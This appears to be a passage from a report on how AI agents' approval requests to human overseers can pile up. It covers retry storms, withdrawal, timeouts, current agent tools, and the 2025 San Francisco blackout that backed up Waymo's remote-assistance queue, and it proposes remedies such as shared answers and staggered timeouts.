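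*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a server handles three requests per round and has room for ten. If more than four are waiting, the excess times out and up to three copies arrive in the next round. A burst of eight requests clears, but after a burst of ten, the server receives three copies every round, as many as it handles, so the queue stays full forever even if nobody sends anything new. The copies never stop because the model doesn't track which requests have been answered, whereas a real agent would stop repeating a question once it had accepted an answer.

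*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to "sins of composition", in which each part of a system responds to trouble in a way that would restore order if it acted alone but disrupts the other parts. In a retry storm, a program resends a request because the first may have been lost, and the server answers requests in order, so it ends up using its time to answer copies of requests it has already served. Approval requests have the same structure. It is sensible for an agent to repeat a question that its overseer may have overlooked, and for the overseer to work through the list in order.

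### How a human overseer differs from a server

A person who has just approved a command can recognize it when it comes up again, whereas a server in these examples does the same work for a copy as for the original. If each copy takes ten seconds instead of two minutes, the 52 requests left after lunch take about 36 minutes, and the queue recovers. This saving depends on the copies looking alike. If an agent rewrites its question each time, perhaps because it has done more work in the meantime, the overseer may have to read it all again.

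The overseer can also use judgement to clear the queue, for example by refusing every request older than an hour and letting the agents that still need an answer ask again. Engineers sometimes restart servers to clear a queue, but that discards useful work too.

In other respects the overseer is more vulnerable. A person stops reviewing entirely to eat and sleep, while a data center rarely loses all its capacity at once. The overseer has time for only five average reviews before a ten-minute timeout. The simulated servers could handle 50 or 90 requests before a timeout, so half a dozen arriving together by chance hardly affected them. Amazon can add servers during an outage, but it's harder to find a second person who knows what the agents are doing. The overseer also gets tired, which a server doesn't, although Huang and colleagues found that overload can reduce a computer's capacity too,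 for instance when it has to spend more time managing a full memory.

In a blog post, Brooker (2021) objects that Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of their work, since health care, operations research and control engineering have long known such problems. If so, the mechanism doesn't depend on the server being a machine. None of the outages involved a queue for one person's approval, so the numbers don't apply to one. But the outages are still a warning that a queue can run well for weeks with a retry rule that will make it fail under stress.

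### Withdrawal that leads to more answers

Withdrawing requests keeps useless work off the list, but it can also encourage agents to ask, as in the earlier example from Wang and colleagues. This follows from the penalties in the example. The agent has one period of other work to do, and a single search shows whether old records contain the information it lacks. As before, there is a 50% chance that they do, the person is available in half of all periods, and the penalties are 0.1 for a search and 1 each for a period's delay, a question and an answer.

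Suppose first that the agent can't search after it has asked. Its best plan is to search in the first period, for 1.1 including the delay. If it succeeds, it needs one more period for its other work, at a cost of 1. If it fails, it sends a question for 1 and does its work while it waits. The person takes two periods to become available on average, and the answer costs 1, so this branch costs 4. The expected total is

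1.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.60,

and there is a 50% chance that the person has to answer.

If the agent can withdraw a question, it does better to ask at once. There are three possible outcomes:

| What happens in the first period | Probability | Total cost | Does the person answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person answers while the agent works | 50% | 3.0 | Yes |
| The person is away, and the agent finds the answer and withdraws the question | 25% | 3.1 | No |
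| The person is away, and the search fails | 25% | 5.1 | Yes, later |

The expected cost is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 3.1 + 0.25 × 5.1 = 3.55. The person now has to answer 75% of the time. The agent finishes three quarters of a period sooner on average, which exactly offsets the cost of the extra questions and answers, so the net saving comes from searching half as often.

The option to withdraw saves 0.05 but raises the number of answers by 0.25, so the gain disappears if each extra answer does more than 0.2 of additional harm to other agents. That is a fifth of the harm from delaying one agent by one period. In this model, an equally urgent agent with nothing left to do waits two more periods on average if it must let another go first, so even a modest chance of such a clash can make the group worse off with the option to withdraw. Wang and colleagues report that withdrawal can also raise the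 number of answers when four tasks share one person.

The agent asks too early because its costs leave out the delay to others, so the remedy is a small added cost rather than a ban on withdrawal. If the cost assigned to an answer rises from 1 to above 1.2, the agent in the example goes back to searching first, and it can still withdraw a question after asking. Raising the cost of sending a question above 1.1 has the same effect.

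The result covers only agents that withdraw a request because they have found the answer, but withdrawing requests at a timeout is likely to have a similar effect. With 27 requests an hour, removing expired requests cut the average wait from 18 minutes to 4.3. Agents that had avoided asking because of the long wait would then have reason to ask, and their questions would take up some of the time saved.

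### Ways to keep old requests from blocking new ones

The simplest remedy is for the software to remove each request when its agent times out. If the agent still needs an answer, it can renew the existing request instead of sending a copy, so the request keeps its place in the queue and the overseer sees it only once. The software can also show how many times the agent has renewed the request, which is more informative than five identical entries.

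Where copies are unavoidable, agents can leave longer gaps between them. If the gaps double from 10 minutes to 20 and then 40, the list after the lunch break contains 35 requests instead of 52. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that growing gaps eliminated the failure in their simulated retry storm. They would not be enough after lunch, because the 35 requests take 70 minutes to review, and during a wait that long each agent still sends its question at least three times. With growing gaps the queue can handle a larger surge, but it isn't safe as long as old copies stay on the list. An agent whose question was overlooked also waits longer before it reminds anyone.

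If repeats are limited, the worst case can be calculated. Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries can multiply the work. With at most two repeats, agents send each question no more than three times, so the overseer is sure to recover if the normal load is below a third of capacity, or ten questions an hour. With one repeat, the load must stay below 15. Most managers would want to use more of the overseer's time than these rates allow. At higher rates, a limit helps but doesn't guarantee recovery, as the simulated servers with three and five retries show. The agent also needs an expiry rule for when its last copy times out.

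Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to change the order of service. If the server keeps originals and copies in separate lines and handles all the originals first, copies can't crowd out new requests, and there is none of the extra delay that growing gaps cause. The overseer returning from lunch would start with the 15 originals, provided the agents accept late answers. If they don't, most of the originals are already useless, and the latest copies matter instead.

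Newest-first service, in which the overseer always reviews the most recent request next, deals with that case. At 27 requests an hour, with stale requests left in place, 20% of requests go unanswered in time, compared with 55% when the overseer works in order of arrival. The average wait is still 18 minutes, but most waits are short and a few are very long. The difference is greater when requests arrive faster than the overseer can review them. At 36 an hour, an overseer working in order of arrival eventually answers no requests in time, while one working newest-first answers 69%. Withdrawing stale requests and reviewing the rest in order of arrival does better still, at 78%.

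Under newest-first ordering, a request pushed far down the list may never get an answer, so its agent needs a safe rule for what to do when the request expires. An agent can also get to the front by sending a copy of its request, as with the other last-come rules. A designer might therefore keep the normal order while waits are short and switch to newest-first only when the oldest request is close to its timeout.

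A short list has a similar effect without changing the order. The server with room for 35 requests recovered because it turned away those it couldn't serve in time. With two-minute reviews and ten-minute timeouts, the equivalent is a list of five requests, including the one under review. The agent in fifth place waits eight minutes on average. An agent that finds the list full is refused immediately and can apply its expiry rule without first waiting ten minutes. If it retries every few seconds, the retries must not disturb the overseer.

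### What current agent tools do with expired requests

Some tools avoid the problem by having no timeout. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, an approval request can stay pending indefinitely while the agent stays paused. If the answer may take longer than the program can reasonably keep running, the developer can have the program save the session, exit and resume later. The request never goes stale, because the agent still needs the answer, but if the supervisor forgets it, the agent stays idle for good.

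Other tools treat silence as a refusal. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's computer, by default blocks a command that needs approval if it can't reach anyone to ask. The user can change this default to let the command run. If a request reaches someone but nobody decides before the timeout, OpenClaw records a denial. It reports denials to the main agent's session so that the agent can stop waiting. It doesn't report them to subagents, which may therefore get no explanation.

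Timeouts can be far longer than ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide for developers of agents on its platform, gives an example with a seven-day timeout, after which the program escalates or rejects the request. It lists typical waits of minutes for questions from connected tools and months or years for approvals in long-running business processes. Few requests expire when the timeout is a week, so a busy overseer has to rely on the agents slowing down while they wait.

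The clearest rule for withdrawal comes from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting AI programs to tools and data. Under this standard, a program whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting. An earlier version, the Model Context Protocol (2025), adds that the receiver should stop work on a canceled request and that the sender should ignore any answer that still arrives. This amounts to automatic withdrawal, but it isn't guaranteed, because these are recommendations and the receiver may ignore a cancellation if it can't cancel the request. A message already sent to the overseer's phone may also have interrupted them by then.

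The standard also allows a program to restart its timeout whenever it receives a progress update, up to a fixed maximum. Software that manages an approval queue could use these updates to tell each agent how many requests are ahead of its own. The agent would then have less reason to resend its request, because the updates show that it isn't lost.

Duplicate requests can also arise when a user reconnects after a break. OpenAI's Codex and Letta, another toolkit for agents, both avoid this by showing the old request again instead of adding a new one beside it. In Codex, a code change titled *app-server* makes the program show pending approval requests under their original ID numbers when the user reconnects. The program also sends a signal when someone answers a request or the program clears it, so that old prompts can disappear from every screen. Letta can recover pending requests and present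 them in a new session.

Late approvals need a safeguard because the decision may be outdated by the time the agent acts on it. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact command, the folder and, where possible, the script file the command will run, and it refuses to run the command if any of these has changed since. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, recommends that approvals also expire, for example after 15 minutes. Expiry can produce more requests, however. Suppose an agent has moved on to other work and checks for late answers only when it next stops, after 18 minutes on average. If its working times are exponentially distributed, 43% of the approvals will have expired before the agent sees them, and it will have to ask again.

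## Whether requests come one at a time or all at once

Most of the capacity calculations so far assume that agents need help independently. In the running example, each agent works for 18 minutes on average before it gets stuck, regardless of when the others do. But a server failure or a blackout can give every agent the same question within minutes, so even a team that is small enough by every earlier formula can overload its overseer.

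Suppose ten agents ask at the same moment, the overseer is free and each review takes exactly two minutes. The first agent doesn't wait, the second waits two minutes and the last waits 18. The average is nine minutes. When the same agents ask independently, they wait about four minutes on average if review times vary as in the earlier table, and about three if every review takes two minutes. For N agents and a review time S, the waits in a burst are

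average wait = (N − 1) × S / 2,

longest wait = (N − 1) × S.

| Agents | Average wait if they ask independently (min) | Average wait if all ask at once (min) | Longest wait if all ask at once (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 9 | 18 |
| 15 | 10.1 | 14 | 28 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 19 | 38 |

Bursts most affect teams that normally have short waits. With five agents, a burst raises the average wait more than sixfold, but with twenty the overseer is already so busy that a burst changes little. A daily burst of ten requests adds only 20 minutes of reviewing, about 4% of an eight-hour day, so average load gives almost no warning of the longer waits.

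More capable agents make bursts worse if the overseer uses the freed time to supervise more agents. In a team at its full fan-out, the last agent in a burst waits exactly one neglect time, which is 18 minutes with ten agents. If better agents could work for 58 minutes between questions, fan-out would rise to 30, and the last agent would wait 58 minutes.

A single burst of requests clears quickly. If each of the ten agents then works for exactly 18 minutes, their next requests arrive two minutes apart and no agent waits. Delays last longer if the event keeps producing questions. If each agent needed another answer after an average of only two minutes of work, the mean reply time would settle at 18 minutes, and on average only one of the ten agents would be working.

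### Why identical agents ask and give up together

A programmer's agents often run the same model under the same permission rules. If their shared test database fails, each one that needs it stops at the same step and asks to use the live database instead. Agents with different models or rules might stop at different points, or some might work around the problem.

Identical timeouts that start together also expire together. With a ten-minute timeout, the overseer can start five of the ten reviews in time. The sixth could start only at minute ten, just as the remaining five requests time out. Because these all expire at once, no requests are left to move up the queue. This removes the main benefit of timeouts in Palm's model, where callers leave one by one and the rest move up.

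If the five agents ask again, they create a second burst, and stale copies of their requests can prolong the overload, as in a retry storm. If they act without approval, they may all make the same mistake. Five actions like the one in the off-switch example are worth 10 in total on average, whether or not the agents face the same event. But if one unknown fact determines all five outcomes, the chance that all five go wrong and lose 150 is 20%, compared with about 0.03% if the outcomes were independent.

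### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented burst of requests involved robotaxis. Waymo runs driverless cars that can request advice from remote human assistants. A car normally treats a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. This report counts that as an approval request, although the cars share a pool of overseers rather than a single one.

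On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to the utility (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a "concentrated spike" in their confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

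The fullest timeline comes from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon but saw no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most of the city.

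The filing describes the cars as designed to "wait until their requests are addressed", and some of them stood at dark intersections until an assistant replied. In ordinary operation, a car resolves most of its requests before a person responds, according to a summary of a letter from Waymo in Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. Those requests resemble withdrawn ones, but a car that requires confirmation at a dark signal can't resolve its request without a person.

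Waymo's cars pull over when they can't communicate with an assistant in time, according to a company letter cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies' remote assistance. The blackout suggests that this fallback didn't reliably cover a car whose connection worked but whose request was stuck in a queue.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that these include stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so they overstate the number of delayed confirmations. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The car may still have received a reply first, because assistants give advice and the car does the driving.

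Waymo had at first refused to give the regulator the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. City officials held their own hearing on 2 March 2026. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says in its summary that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that this is the number of stops.

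The city's emergency director told the hearing that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That hold time doesn't measure how long the cars waited for a reply, and the hearing produced no figure for that. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

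### How many assistants were available

Waymo didn't disclose its staffing on the day of the blackout either. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. All seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their cars request help, so outsiders can't calculate the assistants' normal load.

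A rough calculation shows why a ratio of cars to assistants that works on ordinary days can fail in a blackout. If all 829 cars had sent requests at once to 70 assistants who served no one else and took half a minute per answer, the last cars would have waited five and a half minutes. About two thirds of the cars would have waited at least two minutes. The actual requests were more spread out because the cars reached dark signals at different times. But each car could send another request at the next dark signal, and the assistants also had to serve other cities.

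*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a support center for driverless cars. Each car in difficulty sends many questions at once, because software simulates several possible futures and asks people about each. The paper distinguishes two staffing targets. The first limits the chance that every operator is busy when a batch of questions arrives. The second, which is stricter, limits the chance that the batch contains more questions than there are free operators. The two targets are the same when requests arrive one at a time, but when they arrive in batches, the center can meet the first target and still leave most of the requests waiting.

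In Daw and colleagues' model, the number of operators grows in proportion to the size of the batches. An ordinary call center needs a smaller proportion of spare staff as it grows, because some callers' busy moments coincide with others' quiet ones. Cars caught in the same blackout need help at the same time, so their requests don't balance out in this way. Daw and colleagues still find remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. But they assume that batch sizes are independent of one another, so a blackout that enlarges hundreds of batches in one evening would require more staff than the model suggests.

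### Bad management or outdated caution

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure". Fortune reported his view that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He thought the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having trouble.

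Waymo said its cautious rules had not kept pace with the fleet. It had introduced the confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. A request that takes an assistant a few seconds is a reasonable precaution when ten cars meet a dark traffic signal, but with hundreds of cars the same rule produces a queue, and the waiting cars become a hazard themselves.

The two explanations are compatible, since Waymo chose both the rule and the number of cars and assistants. The timeline supports Koopman on one point, because some signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo then took almost another hour to suspend the service. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals only afterwards. But an earlier suspension wouldn't have emptied the streets immediately. Waymo's incident-response manager told the hearing that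 the company had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot would still have had to cross dark signals.

Pictures of Waymo's traffic jams showed some robotaxis blocking others, and a resident told Fortune that five were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Smith argues that assistants in such jams may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

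This is a separate problem from a shortage of assistants. If three cars are stopped in a line, an answer to the third doesn't help until the first has moved. An assistant who answers requests from across the city in the order they arrive could spend time on cars that can't use the answer, while the car blocking them waits. By the time the road is clear, the earlier advice may be out of date. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry and suggested they could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those due to lack of capacity.

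Smith was speculating when he wrote this, and he also considered that wireless communications may have failed or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo later described a backlog, which supports the queueing explanation but doesn't establish that poor sorting made the backlog worse. Waymo did tell the March hearing that it had since created a triage system for operational problems.

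### What Waymo changed

Besides the new alert, Waymo built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can link dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests for help. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said at the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its emergency hotline staff more training, but declined to say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster replies.

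No comparable blackout seems to have tested the new system since. The nearest test was a flood on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another was disabled elsewhere. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that several cars caused traffic jams.

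The flood is some evidence that Waymo now reacts sooner to a foreseeable event. It provides little evidence about the dark-signal update, because treating dark signals as four-way stops doesn't help a car through deep water. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. A company can prepare an answer to the last shared problem, but the next one may need a different answer.

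### One answer for many agents

When many agents ask the same question, the most effective remedy is to answer them all at once. If the overseer of the ten agents takes three minutes to check that the requests really match and to decide, every agent waits three minutes. If the overseer reviews the requests one by one at two minutes each, the average wait is eleven minutes. The overseer could therefore take up to eleven minutes to review the shared request much more carefully without increasing the average wait.

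The software first has to recognize a burst of requests. It could group requests that propose the same action for the same reason and show them as one item with a count. Waymo's alert uses a similar signal, a sudden rise in one kind of request, which suggests a common cause. Marking the region then removes the need for cars to send more requests of that kind.

A shared answer also spreads any mistake to every agent. Suppose the overseer gives a wrong answer one time in fifty. If ten agents get separate answers, an average of 0.2 agents are given a wrong one, and several errors at once are unlikely. A single shared answer leaves that average unchanged, but all ten agents have a one in fifty chance of doing the wrong thing together. Remote advice does sometimes go wrong. Markey's report describes a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school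 bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Requests that look identical may also differ in a detail that matters. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, so treating those as four-way stops would have been wrong. A shared answer needs a clear scope and an expiry time, and agents need a way to report that their case is different. Where the action allows it, the overseer can let one agent go first and check the result before releasing the other nine.

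### Staggered timeouts and reserve staff

Spreading out the timeouts helps when the questions need separate answers. Suppose the ten agents have timeouts of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 minutes, which still average ten. If the overseer takes requests in random order, they review about 6.6 of them on average, compared with five when every timeout is ten minutes, because agents that give up early make room for others. If the overseer always takes the request closest to its timeout, they review all ten, because each review starts a minute before the agent would give up.

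When requests arrived independently at 120% load, fixed timeouts instead lost fewer requests than random ones. Designers therefore need to know which kind of overload to expect. Short timeouts should go to agents whose actions are easy to undo.

| Arrangement when ten agents ask at once | Longest wait before a review (min) | Requests reviewed in time |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer, ten-minute timeouts | 8 | 5 |
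| Timeouts from 1 to 19 minutes, random order | Up to 18 | 6.6 on average |
| Timeouts from 1 to 19 minutes, shortest first | 18 | 10 |
| Two overseers, ten-minute timeouts | 8 | 10 |
| One shared answer | 0 | 10 |

A second overseer cuts the average wait in the burst of ten requests from nine minutes to four, but may have little to do on ordinary days. A reserve on call costs less but must arrive in time to help. Someone who takes 20 minutes to log in would miss the whole burst, but could have helped on the evening of the blackout. People from other teams can learn to answer one repeated question more easily than they can take over all of an overseer's work.

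San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to draw on a much larger workforce in emergencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Cummings, whose drone experiments added waiting time to the fan-out formula, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both favor extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. A fixed ratio of staff to cars would be a poor requirement because it doesn't account for how many cars one event can stop. The simulated emergencies that legal scholar Matthew Wansley and a coauthor proposed before the blackout would test this directly.

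### Limits on entering the same situation

A designer can also limit how many agents enter a situation where they might all need help. With two-minute reviews and ten-minute timeouts, a limit of five means the last agent waits eight minutes, so all five get an answer in time. The other five do different work or wait outside. This matters more for cars than for software, because waiting at a depot keeps a car from blocking an intersection, where it could hold up an ambulance.

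Waymo has used such limits for bad weather. In May 2026, it paused service in Texas because storms were forecast (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, 2026). It also began restricting access to places where flash floods could occur (Miami Herald, 2026). Passengers lose rides when the storm turns out to be harmless, and a company can rarely pause service before a blackout because blackouts are rarely forecast.

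When an event comes without warning, the software has to use the first few requests to predict that more will follow. If three of ten coding agents report within a minute that the test database is down, the software can pause the other seven before they reach the same step. The overseer then has three requests to review instead of ten, and the longest wait is four minutes. If the three answers agree, the overseer can give the other seven the same answer. This works only if the agents can stop safely where they are, so it wouldn't work for a car in the middle of an intersection.
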